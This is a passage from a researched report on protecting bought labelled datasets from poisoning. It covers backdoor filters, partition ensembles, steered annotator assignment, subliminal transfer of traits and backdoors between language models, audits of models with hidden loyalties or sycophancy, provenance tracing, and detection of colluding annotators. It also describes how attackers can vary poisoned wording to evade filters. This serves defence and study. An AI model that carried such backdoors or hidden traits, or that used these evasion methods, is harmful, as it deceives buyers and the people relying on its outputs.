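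score(i) = Σ exp(τ·sim(i, j))·g_j / Σ exp(τ·sim(i, j))

where the sums run over the verified images j, g_j is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes a candidate if its score is 0.5 or more. Suppose τ is 13 and a candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. Its score is 0.83, so SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to the clean images were 0.75, the score would be 0.41 and SAGE would keep it.

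In the tests on three attacks without a trigger, SAGE reduced the attacks' success rates from between 15% and 100% to at most 5%. Between 35% and 51% of the images it deleted were clean. Against one of the attacks, SAGE deleted about 900 images, while another defence, EPIC, deleted about 20,000 to reach the same 5% attack success rate.

Han and colleagues also tried META-SIFT as a filter by deleting the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean. This removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Zeng and colleagues designed META-SIFT to find clean images and gave it no examples confirmed to be poisoned.

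SAGE was weaker against clean-label backdoors. It reduced the success rate of one from 91% to 13%, but another still worked 46% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. When Han and colleagues picked SAGE's clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class, it deleted at least 1,500 clean images.

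These tests covered only attacks with correct labels. SAGE compares pictures and ignores their labels, so if it started from two confirmed planted white vans, it would probably also flag correctly labelled vans of the same make. The buyer could avoid this by searching only photographs labelled "truck". An attacker could also make the poisoned examples less alike, though this would probably make the attack less effective. Han and colleagues have not tested SAGE against this.

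### Limiting the harm without finding the poison

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method for a buyer who accepts that some bad examples will stay in the data and wants to limit their effect. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of k groups based on its content. The buyer trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote. A bad example can affect only the model trained on its group, so it can change at most one vote.

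Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph of a van, with 35 votes for "van" and 15 for "truck". If an attacker had added nine more bad examples, at most nine votes could have changed, and "van" would still have won by 26 to 24. In general, the answer is safe against up to

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

added or removed examples, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. This is a mathematical guarantee and applies to any attack, however clever. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it covers backdoors too, as long as the trigger would not have worked without the poisoned examples.

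This method lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi reduced this loss for poisoning that changes only the labels. If the buyer can trust the pictures, all the models can share a representation learned from the whole dataset without labels, and only the labels need to be split up. The last column of the table gives the number of changes against which at least half the test images were both correctly classified and provably safe.

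| Dataset | Attacker can change | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

The figures for labels are encouraging, since 392 is more than the 300 planted labels in the invented delivery. But the half of the images that are safe may not include the ones an attacker cares about. White vans of a rare make would probably get closer votes than ordinary vans, and so have a weaker guarantee. A buyer can check this by calculating the guarantee for each image separately.

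This kind of guarantee may be hard to improve by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition ensembles are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

Levine and Feizi's rule assigns examples to groups without regard to their source. If one vendor plants 300 labels, the rule spreads them over all 50 groups, about six in each, and the attacker could in principle change every vote. If the buyer instead keeps each vendor's data together in one group, then by the same argument a vendor can change only one vote, whether it plants 300 labels or 5,000. The guarantee then depends on the number of hostile vendors, not the number of bad examples. For example, if the buyer trains one model on each of twenty vendors' data and the models vote 14 to 6 for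 "van", three more vendors could turn hostile without changing the answer.

Grouping by vendor has two drawbacks. A model trained on one vendor's night photographs may do badly by day. And if only one vendor supplies pictures of ambulances, only one of the twenty models will learn to recognise them, and the others will outvote it. A shared representation should help with the first problem but not the second. With hundreds of annotators, the buyer could instead group the examples by annotator, keeping each annotator's work together in one group, so that each group contains more varied work.

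The guarantee also depends on the buyer knowing the real source of the data. A subcontractor who works for all twenty vendors could influence all twenty models by planting just 15 labels in each delivery. To limit that subcontractor to one vote, the buyer would have to group the data by who entered the labels.

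## Poisoned data in which no single item is wrong

A reviewer who caught every wrong label would still accept some harmful data. Clean-label images are one example, as the inspection experiments showed, although an attacker has altered those images. A model can also learn unwanted behaviour from honest, unaltered judgments, or from text that doesn't mention that behaviour.

### Choosing who judges what

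Suppose an organisation asks members of the public whether a chatbot's answers are safe, then trains a model on their judgments. Nobody has time to judge every answer, so someone has to decide which answers each person judges. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, show that whoever makes this decision can steer the model even if every participant is honest.

In their example, two participants, Alice and Bob, can each judge one of two answers, one about health and the other about politics. Past judgments suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call the health answer unsafe and less likely to call the political answer unsafe. The table adds invented probabilities of an "unsafe" judgment.

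| | Health answer | Political answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 60% | 20% |
| Bob | 20% | 60% |

If Alice judges the answer about politics and Bob judges the one about health, each answer has a 20% chance of being labeled "unsafe". If they swap, each has a 60% chance. If both people judged both answers, the average would be 40%. With or without the swap, each person judges one answer and each answer gets one judgment, so an audit that only counts participation would find no difference.

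Steering works only if the scheduler knows which kinds of content each person is strict about. Knowing that someone is strict in general isn't enough. If Carol is equally strict about everything and has to judge 18 answers, she adds the same number of extra "unsafe" labels whichever 18 she gets.

For a buyer of labelled data, the scheduler would often be the vendor. NIST's definition of poisoning arguably doesn't cover this case, since the vendor neither inserts nor modifies an example. Gold questions wouldn't reveal it, because the annotators answer them honestly.

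### How far assignments can move a model

Liu, Guo and Conitzer tested this on existing datasets in which each person had judged many items. A program used some of each person's judgments to predict how they would judge new items. It then assigned people to the new items to get the highest predicted total, keeping each person's workload and the number of judgments per item fixed. The program had no access to the judgments on the new items until the assignment was made. The researchers trained a model on the selected judgments and compared it with models trained on several assignments made without using any judgments.

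The first tests used four designs on a dataset about chatbot safety. The table shows how much higher or lower the share of new responses the model flagged as unsafe was than the average for six judgment-blind assignments.

| Design | People | Training responses | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 104 | 104 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| S2 | 104 | 104 | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
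| BASE | 144 | 144 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| LARGER | 144 | 432 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The size of the effect is hard to predict, since it differs between S1 and S2 even though both use the same people and the same dataset, split differently. The threshold for flagging may partly explain the difference, because scores in S2 may have moved without crossing it. In an earlier comparison with two other judgment-blind assignments, steering raised the share of flagged responses from 16% to 72% in S1, but only from 0% to 5% in S2.

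The LARGER result is the weakest. Its interval includes zero, and the estimate was −5.5 points instead of +6.1 when measured against the two earlier assignments. In that design, models trained on different judgment-blind assignments disagreed on 13% of responses. Chance differences in who judged what therefore had a considerable effect, and six reference assignments may be too few to average it out.

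The evidence from video is more consistent. In a second dataset, 48 people had rated how hazardous short clips of road traffic looked. Each simulated assignment gave every person 18 of 288 clips, with three people per clip. Steering the assignment upwards raised the model's average rating of new clips by 3.58 points on a 100-point scale, and steering it downwards lowered the average by 3.46, both relative to the average for four judgment-blind assignments. These small shifts changed the share of clips rated as highly hazardous by +12.5 and −9.5 percentage points.

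A buyer might notice the upward steering in an accuracy test, because it raised the model's mean squared error from 0.0419 to 0.0485, close to the 0.0497 from giving every clip the average rating. Downward steering would be much harder to notice, since it raised the error only to 0.0424. It is also worse for a driver-assistance company, because the model missed more of the clips that people considered very hazardous.

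Assigning annotators to items can't produce a judgment that nobody would honestly give. If every annotator would call the white van a van, no schedule will get it labelled "truck". But with three people per item, a majority needs only two, so a few people with unusual views may be enough to decide a label if the schedule can put them on the same item. Liu, Guo and Conitzer checked 120 sets of outcomes, most of them majority verdicts, against the chatbot-safety data, and found that assigning honest annotators could produce 91 of them. Preference data are probably the most exposed kind of labelled data, because annotators disagree about them so often.

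### Fixing some assignments in advance

The main remedy is to let the scheduler choose only half of the pairings between people and items, and to set the other half by a rule that ignores past judgments. Everyone still does the same amount of work, and in the video test the buyer still got all 864 ratings.

Liu, Guo and Conitzer measured the gap between the average scores of a model steered upwards and one steered downwards. With half the pairings fixed, the gap fell by about 61% for two types of image model, from 7.04 to 2.76 points for one and from 9.00 to 3.47 for the other. The scheduler keeps some influence, but can still take account of availability and expertise.

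Another option is to restrict what the scheduler knows. The gap was 2.3 points when the program could link 16 past ratings to each person, 4.9 with 64, and 7.0 with all 288. A buyer may find this hard to enforce, since a vendor keeps records of its own annotators' work.

Content quotas gave mixed results. The researchers sorted the clips into four groups of similar content and fixed how many each person rated from each group. The gap was 5.0 points with these quotas and 6.5 with quotas based on scrambled groups. On chatbot safety, quotas did not reduce the gap in scores, and in S2 the gap in flagged responses was 24 points wider than with scrambled groups. Quotas seem to help only if the groups match the subjects people disagree about, and a buyer may not know those subjects in advance.

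Buyers can also correct the model afterwards, using ratings that the scheduler had no part in collecting. Shifting each model's scores to a common average left some of the effect on flagged clips. When the correction also rescaled the scores, the remaining effects were small enough to be due to chance.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Steering by assignment works only when people disagree. Text written by an AI model, such as a list of numbers, can carry an unwanted influence even when it contains nothing to disagree about.

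Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), such students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers with harmful tendencies also passed those on through numbers.

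The student picks up the teacher's trait partly because both start with the same parameters. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) summarises a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, which shows that when the starting parameters match, a small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher or sideways, but not away. The text therefore need not have anything to do with the trait.

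*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. An ordinary example correlates slightly with many behaviours that do not appear in it, and these correlations can add up across a dataset. In one test, a model learned to answer in Spanish from preference data that contained no Spanish. The effects also carried over between model families.

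This could affect a buyer even without an attack. If contractors paste their tasks into a chatbot, their answers might in principle pass on some of the chatbot's traits, even if every answer is correct.

Studies from 2026 have extended the finding in several directions:

- Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found animal preferences passing through eight further kinds of text, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. The strength varied a great deal. In the summaries, a preference for whales came through almost completely and one for giraffes not at all.
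- *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can pass as well. Students trained on unrelated data improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy, but stayed below their teacher.
- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. A buyer who tests only for a preference for emerald might miss a preference for another colour.
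- Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed the teacher's text altogether. The student learned only from scores that an AI judge gave to the student's own lists of words or numbers. Its preference moved towards the judge's favourite animal in 17 of 48 settings.

The last result matters to buyers who replace some of their annotators with an AI judge. The shifts were small, though. Kim and Choi illustrate their size with one that changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

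### When the transfer fails

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, it was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

The results also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50% of the time when its standing instructions matched those used in training. Without any, it named wolves 13% of the time, close to the 9% from before training. A buyer who tests a model with different instructions might therefore miss the trait, though most of the model's users might not see it either.

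The teacher and the student usually have to be closely related. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained students from one model family on numbers generated by teachers from another, in both directions, and none of the three animal preferences they tested transferred. However, Aden-Ali and colleagues found effects that did cross families.

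These limits make accidental transfer from an unrelated chatbot less likely, but they offer less protection against an attacker, who can choose conditions under which transfer works. Nief and colleagues warn that someone could exploit the effect deliberately.

### Text filters and AI judges

Gisler and colleagues gave text filters a good chance of working. Their teachers paraphrased ordinary sentences, so a checker could compare each paraphrase with the original. An AI judge accepted only paraphrases it considered almost perfectly faithful, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A second AI judge checked a sample of the accepted paraphrases and disagreed with the first judge on only about 2% of them.

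Students trained on what was left still preferred the teacher's animal more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The difference was 19 points for dolphins and 11 for eagles, but less than 4 for each of three other animals. Training on sentences that insulted dolphins had about the same effect (18 points), although a reviewer would, if anything, expect the opposite.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such effects before training. They used four datasets that favoured a particular subject without appearing to mention it. A keyword filter and an AI judge, GPT-4o, found nothing in any of them. Their method averages the model's internal representation of the whole dataset, then adds the average to the model's activations while it answers a test question. The table shows how often the model named each subject as its favourite.

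| Subject | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method got the direction right in three of the four cases, but badly underestimated the effect on Reagan. These figures are the best across several settings, so a buyer should probably expect somewhat worse results. The buyer also has to think to ask about favourite leaders. Every example in the datasets came from a biased source, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder.

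Looking inside the model doesn't always help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's average activations on biased and ordinary number sequences and found no sign of the preferred animal. The two studies used different data and models, which may explain why only one found a usable signal.

A more promising approach asks what instruction would best explain the dataset as a whole. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the observation that if a model wrote the data under a hidden instruction, no other instruction should make those data more probable. Their program, SALVE, works in two steps:

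1. Find a set of numbers that makes the dataset as probable as possible when it takes the place of the model's instructions.
2. Ask the model to put those numbers into words, and keep the sentences that best predict the data.

In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the instruction SALVE recovered named the right animal. Most other search methods never found it. SALVE also worked on selections from real preference data that taught a model flattery or harmful behaviour. Because SALVE works without a guess about the trait, it is more useful to a buyer than a test question about Reagan. But its result applies to the dataset as a whole, not to individual items, so the buyer would have to run it separately on each vendor's delivery and then decide whether to reject the whole delivery.

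In the October 2026 version of their paper, Draganov and colleagues report that poisoned data survived 11 defences that work on the data alone, and recommend adding audits of the trained model.

### Filtering by patterns across the corpus

*TraceGuard* presents a more optimistic view of filtering before training. Poisoned examples have to work together, so its filter looks for what they have in common. The filter works on image-text pairs, such as photographs with captions.

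Suppose forty unrelated street photographs have captions that all end "with a truck nearby", and each really does show a truck in the background. A reviewer would accept every one. The filter computes six features for each pair, which fall into three groups:

- **Neighbours.** Four features compare the pair's closest neighbours by picture with its closest neighbours by text. The forty captions resemble one another, but the photographs don't.
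- **Repetition.** One feature measures how common the pair's most repeated phrase is in the whole corpus.
- **Deletion.** One feature measures whether removing a phrase makes the caption more like those of similar pictures. Without "with a truck nearby", these captions would probably fit better.

None of these features is conclusive, since honest captions repeat phrases too. The program therefore ranks all the pairs in several ways and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking. It sets the number of pairs to remove based on how the rankings agree, then adjusts the set by searching for shared phrases or a sudden drop in the scores. It uses public image and text encoders, so the buyer doesn't have to train a model first.

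Across 19 attacks, the filter removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best of the other filters tested removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the filtered data, 13 of the attacks had a success rate of at most 1%, although one of the 19 had barely worked without a filter.

High recall did not always stop an attack. In one case the filter caught 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack's success rate after training was still 94%, about the same as without filtering. When the researchers removed every poisoned pair, the success rate fell to under 2%, so the 9% that the filter missed were apparently enough for the attack to work.

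Small planted sets are a bigger problem for a buyer. When one attack was tested with different amounts of poison, the filter missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. Forty pairs in a delivery of 100,000 would be 0.04%. An attacker who knows the detection method can also vary the wording. In one case, this cut the filter's recall to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. In another, recall fell to 1%, but the varied wording had also reduced the attack's success rate before filtering from 87% to 8%.

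A buyer can't use the filter to determine whether an attack has taken place, because it also removed 5–10% of the pairs from clean single-source corpora and 20% from a clean corpus that mixed several sources. Differences between honest sources may look like shared patterns, which would be a problem for a buyer who merges data from twenty vendors.

It also wouldn't apply to the other cases in this section, because number sequences have no pictures to compare with the text, and reassigning honest annotators doesn't change the pictures or the captions.

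### Signals outside the content

Even when nothing in the content looks wrong, a buyer can compare data from different vendors. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, assume that data from vendors hired for the same task will teach the same skill but have different unwanted effects. They train one model on each vendor's data, have the models jointly generate new answers, and train a fresh model on those answers.

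The joint answers include only changes that all the models share. Suppose the original model names pandas as its favourite animal 5% of the time. After training, vendor A's model does so 60% of the time and vendor B's 6%. Both figures rose, so the method keeps the smaller rise and uses 6%. If B's figure had stayed at 5% or fallen, the method would have gone back to 5%. (It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.)

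In one test, two sources taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One also carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other a preference for eagles. The final model ended 86% of its answers with a joke, and its preference for the two animals rose by only 0.55 points in total. In another test, at most 5% of the final model's medical answers were bad, even when three of the four source models had learned from bad medical advice. The researchers built these sources themselves, so sources from real vendors may have less useful behavior in common.

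The method fails if one attacker controls every source that has to agree, as a subcontractor who works for all the vendors could. Requiring fewer sources to agree makes this easier. When Narang and colleagues required only three of the four medical models to agree, and three were bad, 45% of the answers were bad.

Egan and colleagues instead compare several datasets from the same source. They train the same model on each dataset separately and look at how its parameters change. A trait of the source should appear about equally in every dataset, while useful skills vary with the task. They therefore favour directions of change with a high average strength relative to their variance. Suppose one direction has strengths of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 in three datasets and another has 9, 1 and 5. The second has the higher average, but the ratio of average to variance is 300 for the first and about 0.5 for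 the second.

Removing the direction suppressed the animal preferences without lowering performance on the tasks. Amplifying it made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, which would reveal the trait to a buyer. The experiments used one small model and did not test backdoors. An honest vendor's house style might also produce a consistent direction, so someone has to check how the direction changes the model's behavior.

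A record of which annotator judged which item might show whether a vendor has steered its assignments, which comparing vendors' labels won't. A buyer who also has the annotators' past judgments could predict the average score for the actual assignment, then do the same for 1,000 random assignments with the same workloads. If the actual assignment's predicted score is higher than nearly all the others, chance is a poor explanation. An innocent explanation is still possible, for instance if the vendor sent health questions to nurses and nurses are stricter about health. Liu, Guo and Conitzer recommend recording the assignment rule and what information the scheduler had, which would help settle such cases.

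The remaining evidence is the behaviour of the trained model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that direct questions don't reveal. An AI agent's success at investigating them depended heavily on how the models had acquired the behaviour, and those trained on demonstrations were harder to audit than those trained on documents. Much of what annotators write for chatbots consists of demonstrations, so buyers may face the harder case.

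Madl found that the right audit also depends on which part of the model carries the trait. A preference for a particular name tends to leave unusually high probabilities for that word, which a scan of the finished model can detect. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, left no such trace. Students acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy even though Madl had excluded words that signal agreement or correction from training. All four audits failed to detect it in two model families. Madl concludes that the best safeguard against such behaviour is to control where the training data come from.

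## Tracing labels to their sources

A buyer can control the sources of training data only if someone records them. This record, called provenance, describes each label's origin and every later change. Counting errors by vendor already requires a simple version of this record.

### What to record

The buyer needs only the vendor's name to find out that one delivery contains too many errors. The other fields help them work out why.

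| Field | What the buyer can test with it |
|---|---|
| Annotator and account | Whether one person or one login entered most of the errors |
| Vendor and subcontractor | Whether errors at several vendors come from the same subcontractor |
| Batch | Whether the errors arrived together, for instance after a break-in |
| Time | Whether an account's habits changed suddenly |
| Labelling tool and its version | Whether a software fault, such as a wrong default class, caused the errors |
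| Version of the instructions | Whether everyone who read the same rule made the same mistake |
| Assignment rule | Whether the people who made the errors received those items by chance |
| Corrections, with the original label | Whether errors that reviewers have already fixed form a pattern |

Suppose a buyer finds forty white vans of one make labelled "truck", all from one vendor. If thirty annotators made the errors using version 3 of the manual, and annotators using version 2 labelled the same make correctly, the manual is probably to blame. The manual is a poor explanation if two accounts made all forty errors while dozens of colleagues using the same version labelled such vans correctly.

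Grouping labels by account can also reveal a problem that barely shows in the vendor's overall error rate. If one account enters 500 of a vendor's 5,000 labels and plants 40 wrong ones, the account's error rate rises from 3% to about 11%, but the vendor's rises only from 3% to 3.8%.

### Judging each source by its effect on accuracy

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses provenance to filter data before training the final model. The method groups examples by one field of the provenance record, such as the device that collected them. For each group, it trains one model with the group and one without it, then tests both on a small set of examples that the buyer trusts. If the model trained without the group does better, the method deletes that group and continues with the rest.

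The table compares this method with an older one that judges examples one at a time. It gives the final model's accuracy on a simulated two-class problem, where guessing would score 50%. Each device supplied 50 examples.

| Devices that sent poison | No defence | Judging single examples | Judging whole devices | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
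| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Grouping helped a great deal when many devices were hostile, although in a test with 100 examples per device, the method stopped helping once half the devices were hostile. The rise between 30% and 50% is probably noise. With only 10% hostile, the method did worse than no defence, probably because it deletes a group whenever the model does even slightly better without it, so an honest device can be removed by chance. In one test, the method needed at least 120 examples in the trusted set to help, and detection was close to perfect with 280.

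Baracaldo and colleagues also have a version for buyers with no trusted data. It sets aside half of each source's examples for testing, and leaves out a source's own test examples when judging that source. They used a small simulation to show why this exclusion matters. When the hostile source's examples stayed in the test set, removing its poison from training seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%. With those examples left out of the test set, the same removal raised accuracy from 82% to 93%, and the method caught the source.

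These attacks were easier to catch than a planted set in a vendor's delivery, because they aimed to lower overall accuracy and the hostile devices sent only poisoned data. A vendor that hides 300 planted labels among 4,700 good ones would probably pass a test of overall accuracy, because a model trained without that vendor would lose more accuracy from the missing good labels than it would gain from removing the planted ones. Baracaldo and colleagues also assumed that sources act independently, and left collusion to future work.

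### From a known failure back to the data

Some attacks come to light only when the model fails in use, for example when a driver reports that the car mistook a white van for a truck. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, developed a method that starts from one such failure and searches for the training examples responsible. (The version they published in 2022 has the title *Poison Forensics*.) It works by ruling out innocent data:

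1. For each training example, estimate how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar estimated changes.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster, by training it to give every class an equal probability on those examples while it keeps learning from the rest.
4. Give the copy the input that caused the failure. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, the attack did not need that cluster, so drop the cluster from the search.
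5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no more clusters turn out to be innocent.

In one backdoor test on CIFAR-10, the original model's average loss on the attacker's label was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. The loss was 0.02 (98%) after the model forgot a clean cluster and 6.91 (0.1%) after it forgot the poisoned one. The difference is so large that the exact threshold hardly matters.

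Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, five of them clean-label. On average, at least 98.4% of the examples it identified as poison were poison, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. In one case the attacker altered only about five of 50,000 images. The search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The poisoned examples it missed seem to have contributed little to the attacks. In an attack that used eyeglasses as the trigger, removing the missed examples lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02 points.

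When attackers tried to disguise their examples as clean ones, the attack usually stopped working before the examples escaped the search. The method also correctly reported no poisoning for ordinary model mistakes, but those mistakes did not come from a large group of similar wrong labels. If a bad rule in a manual had led honest annotators to label hundreds of vans as trucks, the method would presumably find those labels just as easily, because it traces a failure to its cause regardless of intent.

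The buyer can then use the provenance record to trace the photographs that the search returned. Suppose there are 40, and 38 come from a vendor that supplied 5% of the data, when about two would be expected by chance. The buyer can next compare the accounts and manual versions behind the 38. Shan and colleagues note that training data often pass through several layers of collectors, labelers and brokers, and that assigning blame requires tamper-proof records.

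In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) start from the same kind of failure in language models that complete programmers' code. They argue that clustering works poorly there because attackers design poisoned code to look harmless. Their program, CodeTracer, has a language model describe what is unsafe about a bad completion, retrieves similar code from the training data, and asks the language model whether each match does the same unsafe thing. Most of the attacks they tested hid 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files, and they report high accuracy against ten attacks. But CodeTracer needs training examples that contain the bad behaviour, so it would not help with number sequences that pass on a love of owls.

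Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, trained language models to name the dataset behind their own answers. Each dataset had a tag, which the model added whenever a prompt began with a special marker, in effect a deliberate backdoor. The models named the right dataset for about 96% of new questions, averaged over five datasets. A small separate classifier scored 98% to 99%, although the methods that looked at answers from outside the model did much worse when each answer was a single letter. The five datasets differed greatly in subject and style, so twenty vendors doing the same task would be much harder to tell apart.

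In federated learning, participants train on their own data and share only changes to the model, so the buyer never sees the examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing a failure to the participants who caused it.

### Annotators who share rare mistakes

Social networks have a similar problem to buyers of labels, since one fake "like" on Facebook looks the same as a real one. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) therefore searches for accounts that act together. It treats a group as suspicious if at least n accounts all liked the same m pages, and liked each page within the same short period. A looser version accepts accounts that match on most of the pages. Investigators at Facebook examined 22 randomly chosen groups that the program had caught and found deceit behind all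 of them.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to other actions, such as uploading photographs. Their system, SynchroTrap, compares two accounts with a measure known as Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the actions of the two accounts. The top of the fraction counts the actions they have in common, and the bottom counts all the different actions that either took. Two actions match if they happen at about the same time and share something else, such as a target or an internet address. The system then links similar accounts into groups. In one month it found more than two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram, and security specialists who checked a sample put its precision above 99%.

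A buyer could use the same formula on labelling errors. Shared rare mistakes would be better evidence of coordination than matching times or internet addresses, because honest annotators at one centre work the same shifts and use the same connection.

Suppose twelve annotators each label the same 1,000 photographs, and each makes 30 errors, as judged by experts who determine the correct labels. Two annotators' errors match if they gave the same wrong label to the same photograph.

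| Pair | Shared errors | Jaccard similarity | Shared errors that nobody else made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and Eli | 10 | 0.20 | 9 |
| Farah and George | 9 | 0.18 | 1 |

Dana and Eli share nine mistakes that nobody else made, all of them white vans of one make labelled "truck". Farah and George mostly share mistakes that many of the twelve made, such as calling a blurred minibus a van. Jaccard similarity does not reflect this difference, so the two pairs look almost equally suspicious by that measure.

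If an honest pair shares one such error on average, the chance that a given pair shares nine or more is about one in a million. Twelve people form 66 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair does is still below one in 10,000. With 500 annotators, there are 124,750 pairs, and at the same average the chance rises to about 13%. A large project therefore needs a higher threshold.

The count cannot prove that Dana and Eli colluded. They may have trained together, or they may come from a country where people call that model a truck. The buyer could test the second explanation by asking another vendor's annotators from that country to label the same vans. The problem is worse for preference data, because annotators who share a political or religious outlook will honestly agree on answers that most others reject.

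Colluders can also spread their errors across many pairs of accounts. Suppose three people label each photograph, the majority decides, and an attacker with ten accounts wants to mislabel forty vans. Each van needs two dishonest votes. Ten accounts form 45 pairs, so the attacker can use a new pair for every van, and no two accounts will share more than one planted error. Checking each pair separately would find nothing, but checking the whole group might reveal the attack, since 40 of its 45 pairs would share a rare error, while honest pairs might seldom do so.

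Beutel and colleagues show that their rule severely limits an attacker who simply uses every account on one page after another. With example limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week, each further page can soon gain only about three likes a day, however many accounts the attacker has. The maximum a cleverer attacker could achieve is related to a mathematical problem that has been open since 1951. The limit protects labels less well than likes, because a poisoner may need only forty vans, while someone who sells likes needs thousands of them.

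### Designing the work so that it produces evidence

The attacker with ten accounts wins the vote on a van only if at least two of those accounts are assigned the same photograph of it. Suppose the vendor has 200 annotators, and the buyer's software picks three of them at random for each photograph. The chance that at least two of the three are colluders is about 0.7%, so the attacker would win the vote on an average of about 0.3 of the forty vans. If only one person labeled each photograph, the ten accounts would receive an average of two of the forty.

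The buyer has to randomize the assignments, because a vendor that controls them can steer them. Random assignment also does little against annotators who write their own questions and answers, since they can plant poisoned content in any assignment they receive.

A buyer can check a vendor's labels by sending some of the same items to a rival vendor, because neither vendor controls the comparison. In the invented delivery from twenty vendors, one vendor labelled 300 of its 500 vans as trucks. If the buyer sends a rival 250 of that vendor's 5,000 photographs, about 15 of them should have planted labels. The two vendors would disagree on roughly 30 photographs, about half because of honest mistakes by either vendor. An expert would need to look at only those 30, and would notice that half were vans labelled "truck".

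If the vendor had planted only forty labels, the same sample would contain two of them, which would look like chance. A buyer worried about vans could instead resend all 500 photographs of vans, which would cover every planted label and add only 10% to the number of photographs labelled. The rival shouldn't see the first vendor's labels, and the comparison fails if the same subcontractor works for both.

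Trusted items, which the buyer has already labelled, can serve the same purpose without a second vendor. Unlike with ordinary gold questions, the vendor doesn't know which items they are or what the answers should be. If the buyer mixes 200 trusted photographs into a vendor's work, and 0.8% of all photographs show the targeted make of van, there is about an 80% chance that at least one trusted photograph shows that make. But a single wrong answer would look like an honest mistake, so it would be better to include several examples of each vehicle that people or models often confuse. The buyer should also avoid giving feedback on individual trusted items, because annotators could learn to recognise them and warn one another.

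### Official guidance and digital signatures

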